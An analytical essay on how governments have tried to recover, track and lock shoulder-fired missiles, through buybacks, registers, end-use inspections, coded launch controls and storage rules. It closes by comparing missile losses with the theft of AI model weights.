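A buyer with $65 million to spend was likely to raise the price of a weapon that nobody was supplying any more. Once commanders know the CIA will pay $70,000, they have no reason to accept less from anyone else and may hold out for more.

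The evidence that this happened is thin. Border dealers said in January 1992 that Stingers had sold for about $80,000 since the mid-1980s, before the buyback existed. That December, Abdul Haq put the price at $50,000 to $70,000, and a Western diplomat had just heard an offer of two missiles at $40,000 each. A syndicated article in the Sioux City Journal and Stars and Stripes (1993) cites Pakistani press reports of prices above $200,000 while the CIA was offering $68,000.

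If that last figure is right, the price rose steeply in about a year, but none of these numbers comes from a documented sale. Schmetzer also reported that prices had soared, but attributed the rise to the end of American and Soviet arms supplies to Afghanistan. Rival buyers would also have pushed prices up. The CIA probably contributed to the increase, but nobody has separated its effect from the others.

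A higher price gave holders a reason to wait before selling, but it also helped the CIA by making the missiles too expensive for poorer armed groups.

### The missiles bought from one Somali warlord

In 1998 Eritrea reportedly gave about 43 Soviet-type missiles to Hussein Aideed, a Somali warlord who was sheltering an Ethiopian rebel group that Eritrea backed. In 2003 American operatives bought 41 of them for a reported $500,000 in cash, or about $12,200 each. Schroeder says the purchase succeeded because Aideed still had most of the missiles and no longer needed them after making a truce with Ethiopia in 1999.

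The recovery rate of about 95 percent depends on the starting number, which is disputed. Aideed said he had received only 41 missiles, while other sources said 43 to 45. In November 2002, before the buyback, attackers fired two missiles at an Israeli airliner leaving Mombasa in Kenya and narrowly missed. UN investigators thought that Aideed might have sold those missiles on the black market in Mogadishu before the Americans made their offer. If so, the buyback recovered almost all the missiles but came too late to prevent that attack.

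It also did not keep Somalia free of missiles for long. UN monitors reported that Eritrea, Iran and Syria sent several shipments of missiles and other weapons to an Islamist alliance there in the second half of 2006. All three governments denied this. A disarmament programme set up after the alliance collapsed reportedly collected only two of the missiles, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Somalia*.

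### Iraq, Chechnya and Albania

American troops in Iraq offered far less than the CIA had in Afghanistan. From 2003 they reportedly paid $250 for a launcher and $500 for a missile at collection points around the country. They collected 317 missiles between May and October 2003, according to a *New York Times* figure in the Federation of American Scientists' *Iraq’s Looted Arms Depots*. At $500 each, those missiles would have cost less than $160,000. But American analysts thought about 4,000 looted missiles were still missing a year later, so the troops had recovered only about 7 percent of the total.

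One Iraqi brought more than 200 missiles to a collection point in the northern town of Dohuk. He had bought them from other people and sold them to the Americans for $250 each. He presumably made a profit, which would mean that many owners accepted less than $250 for a missile. As a local trader, he had found scattered owners whom the soldiers could not easily have found themselves.

Schroeder worries that such low prices would not tempt insurgents who knew what missiles sold for on the international black market. The Dohuk sale suggests he is right about insurgents, but that other people had missiles too. A looter with no launcher, no training and no foreign buyer may be happy to take $200. A low offer therefore tends to bring in missiles from the people least likely to fire them. This still helps, because those people might otherwise have sold to an insurgent later.

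Russia has run a similar programme in and around Chechnya, paying up to $1,000 for a missile depending on its condition. A Russian official told Schroeder about the prices but would not say how many missiles the programme had collected.

Albania tried a different kind of payment for rifles looted in 1997. From 1999 the UN Development Programme offered the district of Gramsh public works, such as roads and telephone lines, in return for weapons. Residents handed in nearly 6,000 weapons and about 137 tonnes of ammunition. The programme then spread to other districts, and a later version made communities compete for projects. Because no individual got cash, the scheme did not create a market price for looted rifles or reward the people who had looted the most. Its weakness was that households could keep their rifles and still benefit from the public works.

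The Gramsh weapons were only about 1 percent of what Albanians had taken from the depots. The government had recovered 41 percent by 2005, but it used several methods, including amnesties and police searches, so that figure doesn't measure how well offering development aid in exchange for weapons works.

### Testing the explanation

Schroeder concludes that missile buybacks do worst when the weapons are numerous and widely scattered, and when the holders face enemy aircraft. By the same reasoning, a buyback should work when a known holder has most of the stock and the fighting is over.

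| Collection | Payment | Recovered | Holders | Holders still fighting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afghanistan, from 1990 | About $65,000 to $150,000 a missile | A few dozen to several hundred | Many rival commanders | Yes |
| Somalia, 2003 | About $12,200 a missile | 41 of about 43 | One warlord | No, after a truce |
| Iraq, 2003 | $250 to $500 a missile | At least 300, out of thousands | Looters, traders and insurgents | Some of them |
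| Chechnya | Up to $1,000 a missile | Undisclosed | Guerrillas and others | Yes |
| Albania, all methods to 2005 | Public works in some districts | About 41 percent of looted guns | Households and gangs | No |

The five cases fit the pattern, but they are too few to show which condition matters most, and Somalia in 2003 is the only clear success. Having the weapons in a few hands seems to matter more than peace. Massoud was willing to sell during a war, and once the CIA found him, it could negotiate for his whole stock in one conversation. Albania was at peace, but private owners held hundreds of thousands of guns and kept most of them. The failed Somali collection after 2006 also faced scattered holders, but the war there soon resumed, so either could explain the failure.

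Price explains little of the difference in recovery rates across these cases. The CIA paid several times more per missile in Afghanistan than in Somalia and got back a much smaller share. Within one country, a higher offer presumably helps, but it cannot make up for not knowing who has the weapons.

Schroeder gives timing less attention, but it probably matters too, because the buyers a custodian most fears may be among the first to arrive. Iran bought its Stingers in 1987, before the Afghan buyback began, and Aideed may have sold some of his missiles in Mogadishu before the Americans made him an offer.

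No rigorous study has tested whether missile buybacks reduce attacks, because there are too few programmes and governments keep much of the data secret. Researchers have tested buybacks of civilian guns, which are only loosely comparable. *Have U.S. Gun Buyback Programs Misfired?* (Ferrazares, Sabia and Anderson, 2021) compared American cities before and after voluntary buybacks and found no evidence that gun crime fell. The study could rule out a drop of more than 1.3 percent in the following year.

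Australia's buyback of 1996–97 looks more successful. It came with a ban on many rifles and shotguns, so owners could not legally keep them, and it removed about a fifth of the country's firearms. *Do Gun Buybacks Save Lives?* (Leigh and Neill, 2010) estimated that it cut firearm suicides by almost 80 percent. The estimate for firearm homicides was similar but much less certain, and other researchers dispute how much of the decline the buyback caused. The contrast between the two countries is consistent with the Iraqi evidence. When selling is voluntary and the price is low, the sellers are often not the people who would have used the weapons.

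### Destroying weapons before they leak

A government can avoid most of these difficulties by destroying surplus weapons while they are still in a depot, with one known owner and no rival bidders. Since the early 2000s the United States has paid other countries to do this. Schroeder reports that by March 2007 it had helped destroy about 21,000 shoulder-fired missiles and secured promises to destroy 8,000 more. The State Department programme behind most of this work had cost less than $50 million over five years and had also helped destroy nearly a million other small arms.

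Even if the whole budget had been spent on the 21,000 missiles, each would have cost less than $2,400. That is a small fraction of the price of a Stinger in Afghanistan and about a fifth of what the Americans paid Aideed per missile. It is more than the $500 offered in Iraq, but that offer recovered only a small share of the missing missiles.

The comparison flatters destruction, because many surplus missiles would never have leaked. If a missile has a 10 percent chance of leaking, preventing one leak means destroying ten missiles, at a cost of up to $24,000. At a chance of 2.4 percent, the cost reaches $100,000, about what the CIA was offering for a Stinger. Destruction is therefore an obvious bargain in a state that might collapse. In Iraq, looters took perhaps 80 percent of the missiles, so destroying enough of them beforehand to prevent one loss would have cost about $3,000. In a stable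 country with good guards, the same money might do more elsewhere. (Most surplus missiles are also older and less capable than a Stinger, which makes each one less worth removing.)

The main obstacle is getting the owner to agree. Governments often see the missiles as part of their air defences or as something to sell, and some suspect that the donor wants to spy on them. Nicaragua had 2,000 missiles, and none of its neighbours had more than a handful of working attack aircraft, yet its parliament froze an American-funded destruction programme in late 2004 after a political dispute. In Bolivia, American intelligence officers worked with local officials to fly out about 28 old Chinese missiles without the government's approval. The next president promised to punish the officials responsible.

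American law also barred this aid to Iran, North Korea and Syria. No outside government could buy up and destroy Saddam Hussein's arsenal before the invasion of Iraq. The Federation of American Scientists concludes that exporters should not have sold thousands of missiles to such a government.

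## Does keeping track of weapons stop them leaking?

Governments can't destroy the weapons they still need, so they keep registers of them and send inspectors to count them. Tracking can deter losses, because a soldier or a government that expects a count is less likely to sell a missile. It can also reveal a loss soon enough for someone to act, and help investigators work out where a recovered weapon left authorised hands. The evidence is strongest for tracing recovered weapons. Most of the registers that auditors have examined were too inaccurate to reveal small losses, and it is hard to tell how much tracking deters them.

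### How registers go wrong

A register lists each weapon's serial number and where it should be. To find a loss, someone counts the weapons and compares the count with the list, which works only if the list was right to begin with.

In its 1994 audit of American missile stores, GAO compared its own count of three types of handheld missile with the records of the central managers who were supposed to know where every missile was. The three types were the Stinger and the older Redeye, which are both anti-aircraft missiles, and the Dragon, which is an anti-tank missile.

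| Missile | GAO's count | Central records | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stinger | 36,216 | 28,484 | 7,732 more than recorded |
| Dragon | 40,359 | 50,103 | 9,744 fewer than recorded |
| Redeye | 7,983 | 2,753 | 5,230 more than recorded |

These errors nearly cancelled out across the three types. The overall difference was 3,218 missiles, or about 4 percent, so checking only the total would have hidden most of them.

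Depot records were often more accurate than headquarters' records. In Europe, the central records listed 2,185 missiles too many, while the depots' records listed only four too few. But 31 of the 78 sites also had inaccurate records. Staff at one site called the auditors after the audit count to say they had found 70 more missiles in another building.

Some containers had serial numbers written in chalk, and others had two different numbers. When the auditors pointed out that one container's number didn't match the missile inside, a maintenance worker spray-painted a new number on it. Nobody checked whether another missile already had that number. At a factory, contractor staff had deleted 130 serial numbers from a database to make it match the number of missiles they believed they had. If a missile has been stolen, changing the register to fit the count removes the evidence of the theft.

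Matching totals can mislead, as the Army's records from the 1991 Gulf War show. The Army shipped 6,373 Stingers to the Gulf, counted 6,373 back, and concluded that none was missing. When it compared serial numbers, however, it found that 40 of the missiles it had sent had not returned to any Army store or to the other services, so other missiles must have made up the total. The Army also could not tell who owned 1,400 of the returned missiles, because it lacked a full list of the serial numbers it had sent.

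The 40 may have been clerical errors, but at least one Stinger really was lost, and the Army had not known it was missing. GAO reported in 1997 that Pakistanis had found it during the post-war clean-up in Kuwait. It was in Kuwaiti storage from September 1992 until Kuwait returned it in April 1996.

After the 1994 audit, the Pentagon did a new worldwide count to get a reliable starting point. In February 1996 the Army discovered that it had left out 3,949 missiles, which raised its total by almost 7 percent. Some had been in transit, and neither the sender nor the receiver had counted them.

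Neither audit found a confirmed missile theft. But with errors in the thousands, a thief who took ten missiles would probably have gone unnoticed.

### The register of Afghan weapons

The American registers of weapons sent to Afghan forces had similar problems on a larger scale. Schroeder reports that in 2014 SIGAR, the US inspector general for Afghanistan, found missing or duplicated information in 43 percent of the serial-number records in one of the two main databases (203,888 of 474,823).

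Duplicate records make an arsenal look larger than it is. SIGAR's 2014 report put the number of delivered weapons at 465,000. The Pentagon's 2022 figure was lower, at 427,015, even though it covered a longer period. Schroeder thinks removing duplicates may explain part of the difference. After SIGAR's findings, the Pentagon said it had cut repeated serial numbers in the other database from 22,806 to 6,004, and mismatches between the two databases from 14,822 to 1,136.

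The Pentagon could correct many of these errors by comparing databases, without anyone visiting an Afghan armoury. So a register with fewer errors did not necessarily mean the rifles were still there. Even a perfect register would not have stopped the Taliban from taking them in 2021, though neighbouring countries could have used it to learn which serial numbers to look for.

Recording a loss also doesn't ensure that the equipment is recovered. The US Army listed 174,247 pieces of its own equipment in Afghanistan as unaccounted for between 2006 and 2010. By May 2014 it had recovered 23 percent of them, according to a Pentagon report described by the Federation of American Scientists. The recovered pieces made up 44 percent of the value of the missing equipment and were worth about $4,700 each on average, compared with $1,800 for those still missing. Staff may have searched harder for expensive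 equipment, or it may have been easier to find.

### Counting Stingers in other countries

Exporters can also check on weapons after selling them, a practice called end-use monitoring. A country that buys Stingers from the United States must let American officials count them by serial number and must do its own full count twice a year.

From 1982, the Pentagon required its officials to inspect every exported Stinger each year. In 1998 it reduced the requirement to 5 percent, on the grounds that buyers were already doing full counts. It restored the full requirement in June 2003.

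GAO's *Nonproliferation* (2004) found that the Pentagon didn't know how many Stingers it had sold abroad. The Army counted 7,551 from surviving paperwork, while another Pentagon database gave 8,331. The Army had no record of any sale to Egypt, but the database showed 89 missiles there. Offices had lost many of the original shipping lists, or had probably thrown them away during drives to cut paperwork.

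Without those lists, some inspectors had to rely on the buyer's records. In 2003 the only records available in Japan came from the Japanese government. An inspector using the buyer's list can confirm that the buyer has the missiles on it, but not that the list is complete.

Inspectors also disagreed about what an inspection involved. GAO visited three of the American offices responsible:

- One office opened the containers and read the numbers on the missiles, but covered only about a quarter of the country's Stingers in 2003.
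- Another covered about three-quarters, mostly by reading the numbers on the containers, and opened roughly a tenth of them.
- The remaining office covered every Stinger but opened no containers, so an empty one would have passed.

In 2005, the Pentagon set up a central database covering sensitive weapons in 44 countries and issued a standard checklist for Stinger inspections. According to GAO, it did not adopt the recommendation for a new record-keeping standard because it considered its existing rules detailed enough. The rules have required a yearly inspection of every exported Stinger since 2003, but inspectors have not always managed this. In 2003, they completed full inspections in only 11 of the 18 places that had bought the missiles.

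### Monitoring weapons in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has been a much harder test. The United States has sent Ukraine eight types of equipment that it tracks by serial number, including Stingers, Javelins and night-vision devices. An item becomes overdue if nobody counts it within 90 days of its entry in the database, or within a year of its last count. The US embassy in Kyiv closed around the time of Russia's invasion in February 2022, and American officials could not resume even limited counts inside the country until October.

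By June 2023 about 60 percent of the items, worth $1 billion, were overdue. In January 2024 the Pentagon's Inspector General warned that high overdue rates "may increase the risk of theft or diversion", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon’s aid to Ukraine poorly tracked and monitored despite improvements*. The DoD Inspector General's *Follow-up Evaluation of Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles Provided to Ukraine* (2024) found that the overdue rate had fallen to 12 percent, worth $200 million, by May 2024, even though the total value of the equipment had grown from $1.7 billion to $2.6 billion.

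Much of the improvement came from Ukraine's armed forces, which did their own counts of the weapons and sent the Americans quarterly reports. These reports also listed weapons that had been lost, fired or destroyed in the fighting, and American officials then took those off the overdue list. The overdue rate could therefore fall without anyone having seen all the missing items.

Two-thirds of the items still overdue for a count in April 2024 had arrived in 2022, and nobody had counted 91 percent of those since. The DoD Inspector General concluded that Ukrainian troops had probably fired many of them before anyone routinely recorded the serial numbers of used missiles. That is plausible for an army fighting an invasion, but a missile stolen in 2022 would look the same in the database as one fired without a record.

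The Ukrainian reports contained errors too. Ukraine listed 421 items as lost, destroyed or used, then found them during a later count. Equipment that came through other countries was even harder to track, and the database had no inventory data for 30 percent of it. The Pentagon and the State Department had not agreed on who should tell American monitoring offices about these transfers.

Nobody appears to have found an actual diversion. The US military's European Command said the Pentagon had found no credible evidence that anyone had illicitly diverted or misused American weapons, according to *Operation Atlantic Resolve Including U.S. Government Activities Related to Ukraine* (2026), the Special Inspector General's report for April to June 2026. Some weapons may still have left Ukrainian hands, because the Pentagon doesn't count capture in battle as diversion. Ukraine says all its losses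 happened in combat, but outsiders can check little of this near the front.

The statement covers the whole war, including the period when most items were overdue, so a high overdue rate is weak evidence of theft. The rate may mainly reflect how easily inspectors can work. Defense News' *Over $13 billion in US military aid to Israel improperly tracked* (2025) reports that the Pentagon had records for only 44 percent of its closely monitored weapons in Israel in November 2024, down from 69 percent before the war in Gaza. Investigators blamed staff shortages and changed conditions in the country.

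### Tracing recovered missiles

Tracing a weapon requires a less complete and accurate register than detecting a loss. Investigators need a reliable record only of the weapon they have recovered, and they can trace it even if nobody had noticed it was missing.

UN investigators did this with launch tubes from Libya's looted depots. They compared the lot and serial numbers on seized tubes with numbers found in Libya, and linked tubes from four countries to Libyan shipments, the Small Arms Survey reports. The evidence is stronger for some countries than for others:

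- **Tunisia:** The authorities seized eight missiles in January 2013. The investigators checked one, which came from a lot also found in Libya and had a serial number very close to others there.
- **Mali:** The French government traced at least two of 13 seized tubes to Libya.
- **Lebanon:** The authorities found ten tubes on the *Letfallah II*, a ship that had taken on cargo in the Libyan port of Misrata.
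- **Central African Republic:** One tube matched a Libyan lot, but it may have left Libya before the 2011 war.

As the tube from the Central African Republic shows, a shipping record can identify the government that received a weapon without showing when the weapon left that government's possession or who let it go. To find that out, investigators need a record of each later handover.

Investigators also need to see a weapon's markings to trace it. Chad reportedly seized several dozen missiles smuggled from Libya, but by early 2015 it had neither let the UN examine them nor released photographs of their identifying numbers. Egypt published photographs of the right model, but no markings were visible. One militant group blurred the launch tube in its picture. In Mali, French and Malian troops dug up three missiles in 2014, and a photograph shows the lot and serial number of one, but public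 records of Libya's stocks were too limited to confirm where it came from.

Gaps in a register can also make it impossible to trace a recovered weapon. If recovered weapons were a random sample of those in the Afghan database, up to 43 percent of searches would have led to a faulty record. After the Gulf War, the US Marine Corps was missing three anti-tank rockets and kept their serial numbers on file so that it could recognise them if they turned up. The Army tracked the same type of rocket only by lot and quantity, so it could not have identified an individual one.

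Tracing a lost weapon can't prevent that loss, but it can prevent later ones by showing who was responsible. Lot numbers led federal agents to Andrew Amarillas, the Marine who stole ammunition and Javelins from Camp Pendleton. Tracing the Islamic State's weapons showed exporters which buyers had broken their promises.

### Inspection or careful choice of buyers?

The best evidence that Western controls work is still that Schroeder's 2024 study for the Small Arms Survey found no loose NATO-made missiles in the Middle East and North Africa. Other makes were common there. Armed groups in 13 of the region's 26 countries had shoulder-fired missiles, of 12 different models in all, according to AFP's *Portable missiles proliferating in Mideast, N.Africa* (2024). (Bulgaria and Poland had made some of Libya's missiles, but long before they joined NATO.)

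The choice of buyers probably explains most of this. In the larger of the two Pentagon counts from 2004, only 1,142 exported Stingers had gone to Bahrain, Egypt, Israel and Saudi Arabia, the main buyers in the region. Libya alone had imported more than 15 times as many Soviet-type missiles. Iraq, Libya, Syria and Yemen, where governments later lost control of much of their territory or weapons, were not on the list of Stinger buyers. When GAO criticised its inspections, the Pentagon replied that many offices had vetted each sale and that this gave it a high level of confidence that the missiles posed no terrorist threat.

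The timing also counts against inspection as the main explanation. From 1998 to 2003 the Pentagon required inspections of only 5 percent of exported Stingers, using unreliable lists. If yearly inspections had been the main safeguard, some missiles would probably have leaked in those years and turned up later. However, the buyers were still supposed to count their own missiles, and they may not have known how poor the Pentagon's records were. The prospect of an inspection could have deterred them even if the inspection would have missed a theft.

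Saudi Arabia offers some evidence that monitoring deters governments from passing weapons on. It apparently passed Eastern European weapons to Syrian rebels despite signing certificates that promised not to. By 2004 it also had about 600 Stingers, which American officials could come and count, and none of these has turned up with those rebels. This is only suggestive, because Saudi Arabia had bought the Eastern European weapons in order to pass them on, while it needed the Stingers for its own defence. A Stinger in rebel hands would also have been much easier to trace back to an American customer.

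The CIA neither chose cautious recipients for its Afghan Stingers nor could inspect the missiles afterwards, so their spread does not show how much the lack of inspection mattered. Inspection probably helps most when a buyer has firm control of its armouries but might be tempted to arm an ally. It can do little to stop theft between visits, and nothing once the government that agreed to it has fallen.

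## Can a weapon be made useless to whoever steals it?

Unlike an inspection, a lock inside the weapon would keep working when no guards were present. Such a lock is a form of use control, which allows a weapon to work only with a code or key, or at a place or time, that its owner has authorised. The only mature example is the permissive action link, a coded lock on American nuclear weapons. Governments have talked for more than 20 years about putting something similar into shoulder-fired missiles, but have made little progress.

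### The lock on American nuclear weapons

The United States first introduced these locks mainly because of its allies, according to *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (Bellovin, 2004), though the locks also guard against threats such as enemy countries, terrorists and rogue American troops. By 1960 there were American bombs on allied aircraft in Europe. A congressional inspection found one such aircraft ready for take-off with a foreign pilot in the cockpit. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. By one account, Harold Agnew, a weapons scientist on the trip, asked the sentry what he would do if the pilot tried to leave without permission. The sentry said he would shoot the pilot, and Agnew told him to shoot the bomb instead.

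In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks for the American nuclear weapons in NATO countries. The earliest were three-digit combination locks. Four-digit locks followed and let two people each hold half the combination. Later electronic models took codes of up to 12 digits.

The exact designs are secret, but the Small Arms Survey described the principle in its 2015 study of controls for missiles. One part of the lock sits deep inside the weapon. The other part is accessible from outside and holds encrypted information that the weapon needs in order to work. When someone enters the right code, the outer part passes this information to the inner part, which decrypts it. "Either box by itself would be useless." (Proposals to tie AI weights to particular chips use a similar idea.)

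Later models also limit the number of attempts. A six-digit code has a million possible values, so a thief allowed ten guesses, for example, would have one chance in 100,000 of guessing it. Entering too many wrong codes or tampering with the weapon disables it until it goes back to the factory.

The scholars Peter Stein and Peter Feaver wrote in 1987 that experts believed even a thief with the drawings and the skills of a national laboratory could not set off a weapon with the newest locks. There is no public record of anyone stealing an American nuclear weapon, so no real theft has tested this. The Small Arms Survey points out that guards and careful storage also help explain why nobody has detonated one without permission. The locks can't stop someone who has the code, and their main purpose, according to War on the Rocks, is to keep weapons safe in transit and storage.

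### Why the armed forces resisted

Commanders want a nuclear weapon to work every time they are ordered to use it, and never otherwise. A lock helps prevent unauthorized use but may also get in the way of authorized use. The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that no single device could improve both safety and readiness. Officials changed the lock's name from "prohibited" to "permissive" action link, hoping that the armed forces would find it less objectionable.

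Commanders eventually accepted the locks because the locks let them spread their weapons over more places in a crisis without giving up control. Spreading the weapons out made them harder to destroy in one attack.

The US was still slow to install permissive action links. In 1974, during a conflict between two NATO members, presumably Greece and Turkey, the US defence secretary learned that many short-range nuclear weapons did not have them. It took two more years to finish installing them. In 1981, about half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe still had mechanical locks.

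The best-known story of lax practice concerns the Minuteman, a long-range missile kept in silos in the United States. Robert McNamara, defence secretary for most of the 1960s, believed he had personally made sure that these missiles had coded locks. In 2004 Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, said that the air force had installed the locks but set every code to eight zeros so that the locks would not delay a launch. By his account this lasted until 1977. The air force has denied ever using such a code, and the dispute is unresolved.

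The navy did not use the locks at sea, where weapons were unlikely to be captured, no foreign country had custody of them, and a submarine might be unable to receive an unlock code. Launching a submarine's missiles instead required several keys and the participation of most of the crew.

### The promise to put locks on missiles

Shoulder-fired missiles are much easier to steal than nuclear warheads, and thousands of these missiles have gone missing. Protecting aircraft instead would be expensive. The US Department of Homeland Security estimated in 2010 that equipping more than 3,600 American airliners with anti-missile systems would cost $43 billion over 20 years, or about $12 million per aircraft.

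Robert Sherman, a former US arms control official, proposed a "controllable enabler" for missiles. Entering a code would activate the missile for a set period, and it would then stop working until someone entered a code again. Schroeder argued in his 2007 survey that this would also damage the black market. A trafficker is unlikely to pay tens of thousands of dollars for a missile that may stop working a week later, and terrorists are unlikely to plan an attack around one.

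Governments took up the idea after attackers fired missiles at an Israeli airliner in Mombasa in 2002. The following year, the G8 agreed to examine whether it was feasible. Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, the export control group, agreed to put "launch control features" in newly designed missiles as the technology became available. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) adopted the same wording, but the Organization of American States left it out.

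The promise was weak because it covered only new designs, and the features were not supposed to make the weapon less effective for its legal user. A government could comply by continuing to make its old models, and most producing countries, including the United States, had not introduced new ones by the time of the 2015 study. The Small Arms Survey concluded that apparently no missile had a secure use control.

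### Firing within seconds

The need to fire quickly is a large part of the difficulty. Stinger operators train to activate the missile, track the target and fire in ten seconds, and the battery lasts only 45 seconds once activated.

A location lock is hard to build into these missiles because a satellite navigation receiver takes time to work out where it is. A receiver that has been switched off in storage can need 15 minutes. One that has been in daily use needs about 30 seconds, which is still too long when an aircraft is approaching. Leaving the receiver on standby would avoid the delay, but it would require an extra battery that someone has to check and charge. Armies value these missiles partly because they can be stored for years with almost no maintenance.

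Time limits look more practical. A receiver can get the time from a satellite in less than a millisecond and compare it with a stored expiry date. Soldiers could renew a missile's authorisation in the days before they expected to fight, but an enemy who captured the missile during those days would have a working weapon.

The Small Arms Survey considered four places to put a control:

| Place | Advantage | Problem |
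|---|---|---|
| Missile | Close to the guidance system | Little spare room; changes to weight and balance need costly testing |
| Launcher | Newer Stinger launchers already send software to the missile | Has no power to run a clock in storage |
| Friend-or-foe unit, worn on the operator's belt | Troops already renew its identification codes every few days | The missile can currently fire without it |
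| Battery | Fairly simple to make it fail after a set period | The period may have to be long, because buying and delivering batteries takes time |

### Who would issue and guard the codes?

Entering a code would be easy for the soldier, but the system behind it would be expensive. It would need secure places to reset the weapons, equipment to do it, and a way to check that the person asking for a code is entitled to one. A system the United States developed in about 1995 to manage its nuclear codes required 14 custom-made hardware and software tools. Shoulder-fired missiles are far more numerous than nuclear weapons and are spread among many more units.

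Armies would also have to choose how long each authorisation lasts. If a theft is equally likely at any point in the period, a stolen missile stays usable for half the period on average. That is three and a half days with a weekly code and six months with a yearly one. The weekly code is much safer, but every missile would need 52 resets a year.

A soldier who misremembers the code could also lose the missile if it destroys itself after several wrong attempts, but allowing unlimited attempts would let a thief keep guessing. An electronic wristband or key fob would leave soldiers with nothing to remember, but a thief might take it along with the missile.

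The hardest question is who keeps the equipment that renews the codes for exported weapons. If the exporter keeps it, the buyer's air defences depend on the exporter's goodwill. If the buyer keeps it and the buyer's government later collapses, looters could get the equipment as well as the missiles.

### The Polish missile with a starting code

At least one country had already built such a control before the 2015 study. The Polish government confirmed that its Grom missiles have individual starting codes, according to a footnote in Conflict Armament Research's *Weapons of the War in Ukraine* (2021). The War Zone's *Poland Sold Shoulder-Fired Anti-Aircraft Missiles With Coded Locks To Prevent Unauthorized Use* (2021), which drew attention to the footnote, called this apparently the first confirmed case of a use control on a weapon of this kind.

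The investigators had asked Poland about a Grom launcher and two launch tubes that Ukrainian forces recovered after a battle in eastern Ukraine in 2014 or 2015. Poland traced them to a delivery of 100 missiles and 16 launchers to Georgia in late 2007. Georgian troops fired many of the missiles in their war with Russia in August 2008 and abandoned others, which Russian forces may have taken. So Poland was exporting missiles with codes in 2007, the year Schroeder described launch controls as "drawing-board concepts".

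Nobody outside Poland seems to know how well the codes work. One of the two tubes still held its missile, while the other was empty and had a battery attached, as if someone had fired it. If fighters in Ukraine did fire it, either they had the code or the control failed to stop them. The public evidence doesn't show who fired it, or where.

The manufacturer Mesko says in *PIORUN MANPADS* that Poland's newer missile, the Piorun, "can be equipped with an authorization system". That wording suggests the system is optional, although the Polish outlet Defence24 lists a "new launch authorization solution" among the general improvements to the launcher. Army Recognition's *Piorun GROM-M MANPADS* reports that Belgium received its first Pioruns in December 2025 and that Germany had shown preliminary interest by February 2026, but does not mention whether the exported missiles have the system.

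### Storing the parts separately

Storing missiles and launchers separately, as the Wassenaar Arrangement called for in 2000, is a much cheaper way to apply the principle that neither part works alone. Through their membership of international organisations, nearly 95 countries have agreed to keep the two apart in storage and in transport. A 2006 OSCE guide recommends bringing them together only for training, testing or war. It also recommends chaining missiles in bundles of at least 225 kilograms so that thieves can't easily carry them off.

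Launchers are the natural part to guard most closely because armies have fewer launchers than missiles. Small Arms Survey's *Big Issue, Big Problem?* (2004) assumed five missiles for every launcher, and Georgia bought about six for each one.

Separate storage offers little protection in a war, because soldiers have to carry both parts to the front, where an enemy can capture them together. It also depends on the custodian following the storage rules every day, and none of the organisations that adopted the rules can check compliance. Schroeder mentions one army that stacked its missiles in the crawl space under a barracks because it expected the soldiers upstairs to hear a thief.

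Suppliers can also limit how many weapons a recipient holds at once. The CIA reportedly required Syrian rebels to send video of themselves firing missiles before it gave them more. This doesn't disable stolen weapons, but it reduces the number a group can lose or sell.

### Do old missiles stop working?

The cheapest control would be to wait for a stolen weapon's batteries to die. The missing Afghan Stinger missiles, which the CIA spent years trying to buy back, prompted a debate about whether that works.

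The military news site StrategyPage argued in 2002 that the missing Stingers were useless. The battery unit lasts only a few years, and an ordinary battery can't replace it because the unit also cools the missile's heat sensor. The rocket motor becomes unreliable after 15 years, and the first Afghan Stingers reached that age in about 2001. StrategyPage added that there were no reports of anyone using these old missiles and predicted that there never would be.

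StrategyPage was responding to reports that the CIA had fitted new batteries to Stingers it had bought back and found that some still worked. Two years later the Small Arms Survey concluded that many older missiles of all types might still be operational, "contrary to some conservative shelf-life estimates". RANE's *Man Portable Air Defense Systems* (2010) cites research that puts battery life at about 22 years, or less with poor storage. Yet it says the two missiles fired at Mombasa were 28 years old (Schroeder says 24) and fully functional. Those were simpler Soviet missiles whose batteries contain no coolant, so they are weak evidence about Stingers.

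By 2002, most of the missing Stingers probably no longer worked with their original batteries, though some would have worked with new ones. It is unclear whether the CIA fired the ones that "worked" or only switched them on. Even a small working fraction matters to an airline, because if 200 missiles were missing and only 5 percent worked, that would still leave ten. The missiles become less dangerous with age, but there is no set date after which a custodian can stop looking for them.

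A manufacturer could make the expiry date more reliable by designing the battery to fail on schedule, perhaps after one to five years. But armies want batteries that last, and the usual kind stays inert until firing so that it will still work after decades in storage.

### What makes a control likely to be adopted

A use control has to be in the weapon before the weapon is lost, and including one in the original design is much easier than adding it later. Engineers added the first permissive action links to existing nuclear weapons and later moved the locks deep inside. The United States could add the locks because it still held the weapons and had a presidential order to do so. No manufacturer can recall the missiles that armed groups already have, and a control on new models would not affect hundreds of thousands of older ones in government stores.

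The control also has to take the legitimate user very little time or effort, or the user will leave it out or find a way to ignore it. This is easier with nuclear weapons because their crews have to wait for an order anyway, and the code can come with it. A soldier with a shoulder-fired missile may have ten seconds to act and nobody to ask. If Blair was right about the Minuteman, even a nuclear force made its locks useless because it feared a delay.

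One proposal from the Small Arms Survey would avoid the delay. A missile's guidance system could block it from firing at large aircraft with several engines while they accelerate and climb after take-off, which is when airliners are most vulnerable. There would be no codes for soldiers to enter or for the army to guard. But an army might object because enemy transport aircraft also fit that description. A stolen missile would also still work against helicopters and fighter jets.

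## How far does the comparison hold for a file that can be copied?

The history of lost and stolen weapons is a fairly good guide to how custodians lose things, because engineers can be greedy, careless or disloyal in much the same ways as soldiers. It is a much poorer guide to what a custodian can do after a loss, because a stolen weights file can be copied and used repeatedly, while a stolen missile, even one without a lock, can be in only one place and hit only one aircraft.

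### What copying changes

An inventory count can reveal that a missile is missing, but not that a file has been copied, as happened with the CIA's hacking tools. A developer has to notice the copying while it happens or keep logs good enough to find it later.

The number of lost or stolen missiles limits the harm they can do, because each can be fired only once. A thief can run stolen weights on every suitable machine within reach and give copies to others without losing anything, so the limit on harm is the supply of chips and electricity to run them.

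Copying also rules out most forms of recovery. When American operatives bought 41 missiles from a Somali warlord, he no longer had them. A developer that paid a thief for its weights could not tell whether the thief had kept a copy or sold one. Payment might delay publication or reveal how the thief got in, but it would not make the weights secret again. Police who seized a thief's drive would face the same uncertainty.

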